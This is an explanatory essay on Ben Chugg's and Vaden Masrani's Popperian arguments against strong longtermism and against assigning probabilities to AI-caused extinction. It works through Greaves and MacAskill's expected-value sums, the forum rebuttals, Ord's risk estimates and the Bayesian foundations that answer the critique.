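# Ben Chugg's Popperian critique of longtermism and AI doom arguments

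## Who Ben Chugg is and what the dispute is about

Ben Chugg is a researcher in statistics and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. With Vaden Masrani, a friend from his youth in Calgary, he hosts the podcast *Increments*. Since 2020 he has argued against strong longtermism, the view that in most important decisions the best option is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future. He also holds that nobody can give a meaningful probability of human extinction from AI. For both positions he draws on Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then try to refute them. His opponents mostly assign probabilities to claims, including claims about the far future, and calculate with them.

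### Career and works

Chugg studied mathematics and computer science. According to the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI) author page *Ben Chugg*, he spent time at Oxford's Mathematical Institute and worked as lead research analyst at Stanford's RegLab before his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. My Podcast Data's *Increments*, a listing from June 2026, lists him as a PhD student in statistics, and a paper of his from August 2026 gives a Carnegie Mellon address, so he seems to be still working on the doctorate or to have finished it recently.

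His research concerns e-values, a way of measuring how strongly data count against a hypothesis. An e-value is a number computed from the data that can never be negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as a bet. A statistician starts with one dollar and wagers against the hypothesis, on terms that offer no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. The more money the statistician ends up with, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever turning the dollar into twenty is at most one in twenty. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to let an analyst choose the error threshold after seeing the data, which textbook methods don't allow. So Chugg doesn't object to probability itself, which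 he regards as a technical tool that works in some domains and not in others.

Chugg came to the dispute from within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how people can do the most good with their money or careers. In his first essay against longtermism, he admitted reusing a paragraph from a piece he had written for Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Masrani did his doctorate in a machine learning lab that worked with Bayesian methods, and read Popper in the evenings. The two started *Increments* in May 2020, early in the pandemic, mainly so that they could keep arguing, and Masrani has since directed listeners to the first ten episodes for the beginning of their debate. By December 2020, Chugg was writing in support of Masrani's side.

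The texts and debates that matter most here are these:

- December 2020: Masrani's essay "A Case Against Strong Longtermism", followed within weeks by Chugg's "Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress". Effective altruists debated both on their online forum.
- 2021: Masrani's follow-up essays, in which he answers critics and develops his case against credences.
- 2022: Chugg's article "What we don't owe the future", for the IAI's readers.
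- From November 2024: debates with Liron Shapira on Shapira's show *Doom Debates*, the first on the theory of knowledge, the next on superintelligence and AI doom. Shapira is a software engineer and startup founder who has expected disaster from AI since reading the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007.
- August 2025 to January 2026: episodes in which Chugg and Masrani, in *Increments*, respond to a video about the "AI 2027" forecast, work through Popper's account of what makes a theory good, and ask whether effective altruism's founders cared about AI from the start.

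### From malaria nets to the far future

Chugg's *What we don't owe the future* begins its history of effective altruism with the philosopher Peter Singer. In the 1970s Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so a child with malaria has the same claim on a stranger's help whether the child is next door or 20,000 kilometres away. Effective altruism formed around this idea in the early 2010s. Its supporters paid for bed nets against malaria, treatment of trachoma (an infection that blinds people) and cash transfers to the very poor, and they campaigned against factory farming. Chugg calls this the first wave and admires it.

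Longtermism is his second wave. Its supporters extend Singer's argument from space to time, saying that if it does not matter where a person lives, it should not matter when. Because far more people may live in the future than live now, they conclude that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism goes further. Its two best-known defenders, the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, make a claim about value, that the options with the best long-run effects are also the best overall, and a separate claim about duty, that people ought to choose those options. In the draft of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" that Chugg and Masrani read, Greaves and MacAskill say that people evaluating an action can often ignore its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties.

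Longtermist causes received a minority of the movement's spending when Chugg first wrote about them. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg (2020) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations for such causes, had received just under $4.5 million, while "many millions more" still went through the evaluators of poverty and animal charities. He worried about where the movement was heading. Greaves and MacAskill themselves wrote that much of what society prioritises would change if it adopted their view.

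### The calculation

Greaves and MacAskill compare options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 10% chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. Anyone who decides this way will prefer a tiny chance of a huge benefit to a nearly certain modest one, if the huge benefit is large enough.

The enormous number, in this case, is the number of people still to come. Greaves and MacAskill assume a chance of at least 1% that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which they put a billion years away, and about 10 billion people in each century until then. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so

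$$0.01 \times 10^{7}\ \text{centuries} \times 10^{10}\ \text{people per century} = 10^{15}\ \text{people}.$$

That is a quadrillion future people, or 100,000 for each person alive today. The sum leaves out everyone who would live in the other 99% of cases, where civilisation ends sooner, so on these assumptions a quadrillion is a minimum.

Next they imagine a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 to give. Suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. (For the arithmetic to work this has to mean 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000.) A catastrophe of this kind would cost humanity its whole future, so the grants save, in expectation,

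$$10^{-5} \times 10^{15} = 10^{10}\ \text{lives},$$

which comes to ten cents a life. Greaves and MacAskill also assume that the benefit grows in proportion to the money spent. Shivani's $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of the billion, so her share is 100,000 lives.

Her alternative is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill credit it with saving one life per $3,500 donated, so her $10,000 would save about three people. On these figures, the AI grant would do roughly 35,000 times as much good.

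Besides AI, they consider world government. They put the chance of the world coming under a single government within a century at 1%, and suppose that $1 billion of grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts as long as civilisation. Multiplying these figures by a quadrillion lives gives the equivalent of 10 million lives for the billion dollars, or 100 for Shivani's $10,000. That is far below the figure for AI but more than thirty times the figure for malaria. They also apply the reasoning to careers, and suggest that a graduate named Adam might do more expected good by training as an AI safety researcher than as a development economist.

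The calculation does not discount lives for being far off in time, and Chugg agrees that time has no moral weight in itself. He and Masrani dispute the standing of the numbers and the idea that a society could make moral progress while setting aside its present problems. The $3,500 figure is based on the work of GiveWell, which evaluates charities using data collected in the field, but the 1% and 0.001% figures are not based on any such data. They are credences, degrees of belief written as numbers from 0 to 1, and whether credences of this sort are informative depends on what knowledge is.

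### Two theories of knowledge

Bayesian epistemology is the theory on which such numbers make sense. It holds that a rational person has a credence in every claim under consideration, that these credences obey the rules of probability, and that new evidence changes them according to Bayes' theorem, a formula that bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Take a person who wakes up with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. There are dark clouds outside. Suppose that such clouds appear on 80% of the mornings before rain and on 20% of the mornings before dry weather. The new credence is then

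$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{clouds}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The clouds have roughly doubled the credence without settling the matter, and the next piece of evidence will move it again, starting from 0.63.

Weather records could supply all the figures in that example. A Bayesian makes the same kind of calculation even without records, and so can hold a credence about next year's election or human extinction. Shapira, who took the Bayesian side in the debates, described his mind as a playing field of rival hypotheses. Those that gave a high probability to what happened gain weight at the expense of the rest. He said he doesn't really change his mind. He considers both results of an election all along, and a poll that shifts the forecast by one point shifts his credence a little.

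Chugg's alternative is Popper's theory, critical rationalism. When Shapira asked him to explain it, he began with a child learning to ride a bicycle, who tries something, falls off, learns from the mistake and tries again, gradually making fewer errors. According to Chugg, Popper took the same view of knowledge in general. People guess how some part of the world works. In science, they then derive a prediction from the guess and test it. If the prediction fails, they count the theory as false and look for a better one. A successful prediction doesn't prove the theory, since a later test may refute it. Masrani added that people have to look for evidence, especially evidence against their own view, rather than passively take it in until their belief in a hypothesis reaches some threshold.

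Popper developed these ideas in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, when the philosophers and scientists of the Vienna Circle were asking how science could justify its claims and which statements had meaning. He thought both questions were unproductive. On Chugg's reading, Popper gave up on certainty but still sought truth, holding that a theory can come closer to the truth than the one before it, though nobody can ever be sure that it is true. Shapira saw little to object to in this, since Bayesians also avoid credences of exactly 0 or 1.

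Chugg used the example of a satellite to illustrate the difference. Engineers who design one rely on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, although physicists know that it fails to account for some effects at very small scales. Giving the theory a credence of 1 would mean ignoring this known fault. The engineers adopt it for the job because the arguments for it are good, rather than taking a weighted average of all the available theories of physics. Shapira answered that he needs high credence only in the predictions that keep the satellite in orbit, and that he would be more than 99% sure of those. Chugg doubted that anyone has such a list of weighted theories in their head.

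Much of the Popperian side of the debate reaches its audience through David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing who popularised Popper in *The Fabric of Reality* and *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch added a test for explanations: a good one is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of the facts. His example is the seasons. A myth that blames winter on a grieving goddess would work as well with another god and another grief, whereas the tilt of the Earth's axis determines when winter comes and requires that it be summer in the other hemisphere. Deutsch also emphasised, more than Popper did, that nobody can foresee knowledge that does not yet exist. He combined this claim with the optimistic view that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, so people can in principle overcome them.

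Masrani calls himself a thorough Popperian, though he has some distaste for others who use the label. Chugg is more reluctant to use it. He told Shapira that he had read some of Popper's works in detail, but by no means all of them, and that he had become allergic to labeling himself with any view. If pressed, he would say that critical rationalism makes more sense than any other theory of knowledge he has encountered. He declined to speak for Popper or Deutsch and wanted to argue about particular claims instead. He also declined to state a P(doom), his own probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, because he said any number would rest on a gut hunch and vary wildly from day to day.

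## The case against strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill base their view on the assumptions that the expected number of future people is vast and that consequences matter equally whenever they occur. Masrani (2020) denies both. Chugg agrees that distance in time has no moral weight. He instead criticizes how longtermists choose their numbers and warns about what would happen to a society that stopped attending to its present problems.

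### Numbers that can always change

In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg argues that nothing could ever count against the longtermist calculation, because no data constrain the probability or the number of future people used in it. If a critic lowers one of them, a longtermist can raise the other until the far future again outweighs the present. Chugg compares this to an astrologer's prediction that struggle lies ahead. He says people discard irrefutable reasoning in other fields and should discard it in ethics too.

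The sums do leave a lot of slack. Chugg lowers the cut in AI risk that $1 billion is supposed to buy from 0.001% to 0.00001%, or one chance in 10 million. The billion dollars then saves

$$10^{-7} \times 10^{15} = 10^{8}\ \text{lives},$$

and $10,000 still saves 1,000. Chugg says only that this is "more than twice" as good as malaria nets. On the figure of about three lives per $10,000 for nets, it is about 350 times as good. To find the break-even point, note that a billion dollars' worth of nets saves about 286,000 people. The AI grants match that if they cut the risk by

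$$\frac{286{,}000}{10^{15}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-10},$$

or 3 chances in 10 billion.

Chugg then imagines a sceptic whose figure is far lower still, at 10⁻¹⁹%. A longtermist could respond by assuming 10⁶⁴ future beings, an estimate Chugg takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The expected number of lives saved would then be astronomical again. Bostrom's number describes how large the future could be, so an expected value would also need to include the probability that it gets that large. But even if that probability were one in 10³⁷, the AI grant would be back ahead of the nets.

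The size of the future matters less here than Chugg suggests, though. If the 0.001% figure is right, the AI grant would save as many lives per dollar as nets even if only 29 billion people were still to come, fewer than three centuries' worth at Greaves and MacAskill's rate. Counting only the 10 billion people they take to be alive today, $10,000 would save one life through the AI grant and three through nets. So the comparison depends mostly on whether a billion dollars can cut the risk by one in 100,000, and nobody has data on that.

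Effective altruists replied that "irrefutable" was the wrong word. A commenter whom Chugg addresses as Fin pointed out that any estimate of humanity's future numbers can eventually be checked, like astronomers' predictions about the Sun. Evidence could also change the estimate now, for example if it showed that people could never settle space. Another commenter, Jack, mentioned the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that destroys nearly all civilisations before they spread. If that became the best explanation of why nobody has seen aliens, the expected number of future people would fall. Chugg conceded that the claims are "technically falsifiable" and called them "easily varied" instead, which is the fault Deutsch finds in bad explanations. He added that a Bayesian would give the filter only some probability, so the expected number could still be vast. Jack answered that being able to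 manipulate the numbers is a problem only if somebody does it, and that Greaves and MacAskill had taken their figure of a billion years from an academic source.

The better objection is that the numbers are "easily varied", but they can vary in both directions. In the discussion of *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, by MichaelA (2021), the forum user MichaelStJules listed ways in which AI safety work could backfire. It might create a false sense of security, speed up AI development, or slow it only in the most careful countries. If the grants raised the risk by one in 100,000, the same arithmetic would attribute 100,000 expected deaths to the $10,000 donor. Chugg says that longtermism wins the contest of big numbers "every time". Inputs this easy to vary can also make it lose, which is no more help to a donor who needs the calculation for guidance.

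These objections don't challenge the moral claim that future lives count equally. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who defended longtermism on the forum, told Chugg that his objection sounded less like "longtermism is wrong" than like a complaint about the practical advice people were hearing. But strong longtermism is partly a claim about the options people actually have, and that claim needs reliable figures. Chugg's objection therefore weakens the case for strong longtermism itself, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

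Greaves and MacAskill have since moved some way towards him. In 2019 they thought the most serious objection was that the effects of an action fade with time. *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update* (2021), a reader's summary of their revised paper, instead lists the weak points as the cost-effectiveness numbers, "cluelessness" about long-run effects, and the worry that expected value is too "fanatical" a guide when the decision depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* illustrates fanaticism with the same one chance in 100,000, bought with a billion dollars that could almost certainly have helped many people. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities are not problematically small for a whole society, though they may be for a single donor. They also lean towards accepting fanaticism, because they think every way of avoiding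 it has drawbacks that are too serious. These replies support acting on a small probability once someone has established it, but they don't help establish whether the true figure is one in 100,000 or one in 100 billion, and at one in 100 billion the nets would be the better choice.

### An expected value that may not exist

Masrani goes further and argues that the expected size of the future is undefined. Calculating it would require probabilities for all possible futures, and there are infinitely many, because any finite list can be extended with a future in which someone shouts "one", another in which someone shouts "two", and so on. He then pictures an endless row of alternating white and black balls, half of which seem to be black. But neither colour ever runs out, so someone could rearrange the same balls with two black ones after each white one, and then two thirds would seem to be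 black. If the black balls are futures in which humanity dies out, the "probability" of extinction depends on the order in which someone lists the futures. Masrani concludes that this probability is meaningless, and that expected values over all possible futures are too.

The reshuffling defeats only one way of assigning probabilities, which is to count cases and divide by the total. Probabilities can instead belong to the balls themselves. Give the first ball in the alternating row a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. These add up to 1, and the black balls, in second, fourth and sixth place, have a total of

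$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{64} + \dots = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Moving a ball doesn't change its probability, so the total for black stays at one third. Scientists routinely assign probabilities this way. One forum critic, Max_Daniel, gave the example of a radioactive atom, which could decay at any of infinitely many moments but still has a definite probability of decaying in the next ten minutes.

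In *A case against strong longtermism*, the forum thread on Masrani's essay, a commenter asked him whether he meant that no probabilities exist for the set of futures or that nobody knows how to choose the right ones. Masrani chose the second, saying that without data, nothing favours one assignment over another. That is a serious point, but it has little to do with whether the set of futures is infinite. People could assign infinitely many different probabilities to heads even though a coin has only two sides.

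Critics also objected that the argument would rule out expected values for next week. Max_Daniel said that a world due to end in two weeks would also have infinitely many possible futures, since a housemate could walk in and shout any number. By Masrani's reasoning, nobody could then give probabilities for how many guests will come to a Christmas party. Another critic, elliotthornley, asked whether to bet on a six-sided or a twenty-sided die landing on 1. The six-sided die is plainly the better bet, even though someone could shout any number while it is in the air. One of Masrani's supporters answered that a die has only six relevant outcomes. elliotthornley replied that a longtermist can simplify in the same way, by considering only whether humanity goes extinct before 2100.

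Masrani replies in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* that probability is a tool. People assign a probability of 1/6 to each face of a die because it is useful, and they might choose other numbers if the die were going to land in sand. They don't have to assign a probability to everything. A longtermist may also assume probabilities for the far future, but must then defend them with data or a physical theory, and Masrani thinks neither is available. With this reply, his argument no longer rules out using probabilities for the Christmas party, but it now depends on the objection about missing data instead of the infinite row of balls.

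He has a second line of attack, which works only against people who think they must have a credence in everything. Decision theorists have invented a gamble called the Pasadena game, in which gains and losses alternate, growing larger as they become less likely. Each payoff multiplied by its probability gives the series

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} + \dots,$$

whose total depends on the order of addition. With a suitable order it comes to any number at all, so the game has no expected value. The trouble then spreads. Someone who gives even a minute probability to playing the Pasadena game after ordering a pizza can no longer calculate the expected value of the pizza. Masrani's instrumentalist can ignore the game, whereas a strict Bayesian has no obvious right to give it a probability of exactly zero. The difficulty is real, but it is as much a difficulty for ordering dinner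 as for longtermism.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, has a more careful argument for something close to Masrani's conclusion. He sets infinite values aside and describes a future that might really happen. Humanity spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, and life in them may turn out good or bad on average. Wilkinson calls the resulting spread of possible values the Aquila game. For a very large total value *v*, its probability density is roughly

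$$p(v) = \frac{a}{|v|^{3/2}},$$

where *a* is a constant. The good outcomes between 1 and some large number *V* then contribute

$$\int_{1}^{V} v \cdot \frac{a}{v^{3/2}}\,dv = 2a\left(\sqrt{V} - 1\right)$$

to the expected value, which grows without limit as *V* does. The bad outcomes contribute an equally unlimited negative amount, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Here every probability is well defined and only the expected value fails to exist. If this story has any probability above zero, Wilkinson argues, no option has an expected value, including the choice between Sugar Puffs and Frosties for breakfast.

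He takes this as a reason to repair the theory. One repair is to give extreme gains and losses progressively less weight, which may undermine longtermism. He prefers a second repair, which compares two options by the difference in their value. It removes an equally small probability from the best and worst ends of the range of possible differences, averages the rest, and takes the limit of that average as the removed probability shrinks to zero. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, this method ranks even the smallest reduction in extinction risk above any finite benefit to people alive now. If the future is more likely to be bad, the method favours raising the risk just as strongly.

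So the failure of ordinary expected values doesn't refute longtermism, as Masrani hoped it would, and Wilkinson's repair makes longtermism more extreme. But that result depends on assigning some probability to endless growth. Anyone who shares Masrani's view of probability can decline to assign one, and has a reason to decline if they find the result absurd.

### Moral progress and the correction of errors

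Chugg's main argument concerns how people come to know what is right. It has four premises:

1. People make mistakes, and their solutions bring new problems. Painkillers led to an opioid epidemic and cars to car crashes.
2. Moral ideas improve as other ideas do, when people act on them, see what goes wrong and criticise the results. Nobody before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour day.
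3. Future problems will depend on solutions that nobody has found yet, so nobody can know now what they will be.
4. Attention is zero-sum. People who are guessing about the distant future are not working on the problems in front of them.

Chugg concludes that longtermism would cut off the feedback people use to correct their moral errors. He says that if the world had adopted it a century ago, people would have ignored measles, HIV/AIDS and factory farming. The two waves of effective altruism in his 2022 essay *What we don't owe the future* differ in whether they get this feedback. A charity that distributes bed nets can find out within a few years whether fewer children are dying, and change its methods if they aren't, but donors who give to benefit people in the year 3020 will never learn whether it worked.

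The premise about future problems comes from Popper, who argued that history depends on what people come to know, and that nobody can know today what will be discovered only tomorrow. Masrani's example is someone living in 1200, who could not have given the internet even a low credence because they could not have conceived of it. Popper also offered a proof using machines, and credited the idea of the machines to Alan Turing. In a reconstruction by a commenter on Masrani's thread, two identical machines start in identical states, and one has to predict what the other will have written by a certain time. They run in step, so they must finish together. But the predictor's answer has to include a description of the other machine's answer, which makes it longer, so the predictor must finish later. The contradiction means that no machine can make every such prediction, and in particular that none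 can predict the growth of its own knowledge.

As the commenter noted, this rules out exact and complete predictions but leaves room for partial ones. Max_Daniel added that Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen under given conditions. Climate policy needs only conditional predictions like these. Governments have good reason to cut emissions even though the climate of 2100 depends on batteries and carbon capture methods that nobody has invented yet. Popper's argument is therefore much weaker against the claim that a nuclear war would leave people in a thousand years worse off than against claims to know what those people will need.

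Masrani also draws a moral argument from Popper. In the essay "Utopia and Violence", Popper urged people to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease rather than work towards a distant ideal society. He argued that people can agree about present evils because those who suffer can describe them. He also held that no generation may be sacrificed for later ones, however many of them would profit, and that "our immediate duties are undoubtedly to the present generation and to the next". Masrani concludes that people should be biased towards the present because tomorrow may never come and now is the only time anyone can help. Without that bias, a longtermist could neglect the next thousand years for ever, because there will always be a next thousand years.

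MichaelA replied that Greaves and MacAskill reject only *pure* time preference, which means caring less about an event merely because it comes later. They accept the chance that tomorrow never arrives as a separate reason for discounting. Pure time preference is hard to defend. Resetting a bomb in a classroom to go off in ten years instead of one does not make the children's deaths any less bad. Longtermism also would not have to hold forever, since the case for it weakens once people can do less to change the long run. Popper's rule about concrete evils conflicts less with longtermism than Masrani supposes, because a person can work to prevent a catastrophe without any picture of an ideal society. Popper's warning against sacrificing a generation is a stronger objection. MichaelA granted that the best policy for the long term might leave people worse off in the near term, and was mostly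 prepared to accept that.

Chugg's argument depends on the claim that longtermists would neglect present problems, which they mostly deny. It doesn't require a bias towards the present. Cotton-Barratt thought the 2019 line about ignoring the first 100 or even 1,000 years left out an important qualification, which is that near-term effects matter a great deal as means to long-term ones and supply almost everything anyone can learn about the long term. *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update* gives the revised definition, which contains no instruction to ignore anything. Under this definition, strong longtermism is the view that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. That is more careful, but it still gives the welfare of people alive now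 little influence on those decisions.

Chugg anticipated the reply that present work has value as a means. He asked what the label "longtermism" adds if longtermists concentrate on current problems. If they don't, he argued, his criticism applies to whatever share of their attention goes elsewhere. One commenter answered that attention to the present and attention to the long term support each other, because present problems provide feedback and a long view helps people choose among them. The commenter thought that in a world of convinced longtermists, more than 90% of attention, and perhaps more than 99%, would go to things that already look like problems. Chugg said he was tempted to concede the point and asked only that his critique apply to the remainder. Masrani was also ready to support a longtermism that valued present work for the knowledge it creates. Greaves and MacAskill's 2019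 draft had already included a section on speeding up progress.

Longtermism already had more support than Chugg had implied. A commenter called AGB pointed out that the $4.5 million fund he cited was tiny compared with Open Philanthropy. In January 2018, that foundation planned to give more than half its money to longtermist areas. In a survey of effective altruists, 41% put the long-term future first. A programme officer at the foundation replied that it still made far more grants for near-term causes, and that many longtermists, including the officer, supported both.

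A harder problem for Chugg is that nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone, so trial and error is a poor method for handling such dangers. Chugg writes that the best people can do for the future is to protect their ability to make progress and correct their mistakes, and by that standard extinction is the worst error. This objection doesn't depend on a quadrillion future people. One commenter on Masrani's thread argued that being killed is also the worst thing that could happen to the people alive now. Chugg can fairly answer that the objection doesn't show which precautions work, and that a precaution against a misunderstood danger may itself be a mistake that nobody notices.

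In practice Chugg accepts much of the point. He expects that effective altruists who gave up longtermism would still work to reduce the threat of nuclear war and pandemics, and he approves, because those problems exist and need no assumptions about the number of future people. He told a commenter that nuclear weapons are real, that countries have used them and threatened to use them again, and that everyone knows what they can do. He objects to work on dangers that he regards as guesses, so his position depends heavily on when a danger stops being a guess. Masrani said on the forum that he did not consider human extermination by AI a "current problem", and suggested that this was the real disagreement.

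## Whether extinction from AI can be given a probability

Shapira asks every guest on *Doom Debates* for a P(doom). When Chugg declined to give one in November 2024, he said he would be unwilling to defend or bet on a number that changed from day to day. He thought people should discuss their particular disagreements instead of putting numbers on guesses and calculating with them as if they were knowledge. Masrani refused on principle and wouldn't even say whether the chance of human extinction or collapse within a century was above one in a million. He did say what he believed, though, which was that AI doom belonged in the same category as the Rapture.

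Shapira then asked whether the next century felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said solid, but conceded that he wouldn't have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Chugg said he worried about nuclear war and about conflicts that might make it more likely. Both men compare dangers and adjust their level of worry to events, but they deny that this level of worry is a probability.

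### Counted probabilities and guessed ones

Chugg accepts probability estimates for asteroid impacts because astronomers have counted the asteroids, physics explains their orbits, and engineers know something about deflecting them. He thinks that nobody has a comparable model of geopolitics, and that probability therefore isn't useful for thinking about nuclear war. Masrani suggested using one word for probabilities that come from data and another for strength of opinion, so that nobody could confuse them.

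Their main target was the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His figures include:

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
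| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The speakers misremembered some of these. Masrani put the volcano figure at around one in a million, and Shapira put the nuclear figure at roughly 10%. (Ord's 1 in 1,000 is the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's prospects, which is much lower than the chance of a nuclear war.)

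Chugg called it an "illegal move" to combine such different estimates into a single total, but the mixing barely affects the total. Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000, and without them the total would still be 1 in 6. Almost all of it comes from guesses, and more than half comes from the guess about AI. Chugg's objection is stronger when applied to comparisons between the estimates. A reader who sees 1 in 10 for AI beside 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids will conclude that AI is 100,000 times as dangerous, although only the asteroid figure has a catalogue of observations behind it. Ord does warn that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, but that is a small margin for a number that no data constrain.

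The two kinds of probability are hard to separate. The geological record shows how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has observed what such an impact does to an industrial civilisation, so the asteroid figure also involves some judgement. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg had conceded that GiveWell's estimates and estimates of AI risk differ in degree rather than in kind. He added that each step away from data brings in more subjectivity and deserves more scepticism. This view is easier to defend than Masrani's two separate concepts, but Chugg uses it to reject any number for AI risk, when it is only a reason to trust the number less.

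Shapira tested the separation by comparing two risks over the next century. He put the chance of a large asteroid strike at less than one in a million. He couldn't say whether the chance of nuclear war was 1%, 5% or 90%, but he was confident that it was more than ten times the chance of the asteroid strike. Chugg asked what true value such estimates were supposed to approximate, since all three men were treating the world as deterministic. Shapira replied that probability is in the mind of whoever models the world. Neither opponent rejected the comparison, and it would be hard to reject. On Shapira's asteroid figure, it could be false only if the chance of nuclear war in a century were below one in 100,000. Even without a data set, one can judge that too low, because several states keep nuclear weapons ready to fire and one has used them in war.

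People can sometimes compare a risk estimated by counting past cases with one that can't be estimated that way. Shapira's example works because the threshold is so low and the danger so familiar. It helps much less with extinction from AI, where a sceptic may well believe that one in 100,000 is too high and the two sides disagree about machines that do not yet exist.

### Arguments without numbers

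Chugg explained his alternative with two imaginary analysts. One puts the chance of nuclear annihilation in the next fifty years at 1 in 10, and the other at 1 in 50. Each will ask the other why, they will discuss mobilisation, arsenals and the incentives of governments, and one may persuade the other. A Bayesian would then write down a new probability. Chugg would leave out that step because he thinks the number adds nothing to the arguments. When Shapira gave several reasons for thinking that a stranger's coin was fair and then added that he was 97% sure, Chugg said that he and Masrani were giving the same reasons without the number.

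Masrani accepts five-point survey scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the ten-point scales that doctors use, but he objects to calling the answer a probability. People are tempted to multiply a credence of 0.7 by a quadrillion future people, which nobody would do with a 7 on a survey.

Expressing risk in words instead of numbers has its own drawback, because people interpret the same words differently. According to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked 23 NATO analysts to translate phrases from intelligence reports into percentages. One might take "probable" to mean a 30% chance, and another 80%. Chugg's two analysts might both call nuclear war a serious danger and wrongly believe that they agree.

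A forum user called Linch raised a similar worry in a comment on Chugg's 2020 essay. Chugg had written that if one person thinks AI safety work will cut existential risk by 5% and another says 10⁻¹⁹%, there is no way to decide between them. Linch proposed checking how accurate each person's predictions had been on other questions, but granted that such checks become meaningless for very small probabilities, possibly those below one in a thousand. He also disliked what he called "epistemic anarchy", in which people say the future is too uncertain for numbers and then trust their unquantified intuitions. He thought people can easily lie with numbers, including to themselves, but that it is even easier to lie without them.

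Chugg replied that people should judge arguments directly rather than defer to someone's past success. He said that putting probabilities on unknowable events gives a false sense of security. In his view, people who admit their ignorance will expect every decision to have bad side effects, and will make sure that they can criticise and correct their decisions. Another commenter agreed that explicit probabilities can make people overconfident or too attached to their first figure. But the commenter noted that nobody has time to assess every argument, and that most people who accept climate science do so because they trust the scientists. The commenter also thought forecasts could help with the criticism Chugg wanted.

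That last point is awkward for a Popperian. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, makes it in an article that Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes. Tetlock and his co-author say that most experts barely beat chance when they predict events five years ahead, but they still recommend stating numerical probabilities, because others can score them and the forecaster can learn from the result. A person who says only that a danger is serious can rarely be proved wrong. Linch's method still fails on the question Chugg most wants answered, because no forecaster has a track record on human extinction.

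### Bets, axioms and ranges

Masrani offered to compare dangers instead of giving numbers, but enough comparisons can determine a number. Someone could be asked whether extinction from AI this century is more or less likely than a 1,000-ticket lottery picking one of ten named tickets, then one of eleven, and so on. If they could answer every such question consistently, their answers would fix a probability to within one part in a thousand, and a larger lottery would narrow it further. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that if someone's comparisons are complete and meet certain consistency conditions, exactly one assignment of probabilities fits them. Masrani can avoid this result by denying that his comparisons are complete. He may be sure that AI doom is less likely than heads on a coin toss but have no view on how it compares with the ten tickets, and logic doesn't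 require him to form one.

Another argument for credences concerns betting. Suppose someone considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if a candidate wins an election, and 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the candidate loses. A bookmaker can sell this person both tickets for $1.10, and the tickets will pay one dollar in total whatever happens, so the buyer is certain to lose 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and anyone whose prices break the rules of probability can be sold one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents this argument as an attempted foundation for Bayesian epistemology and discusses alternatives to it.

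Shapira's side also relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which another physicist, E. T. Jaynes, made central to his account of rational thought. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a claim is a single real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and of B given A. These assumptions, together with some technical conditions, imply that the numbers can be rescaled to obey the rules of probability.

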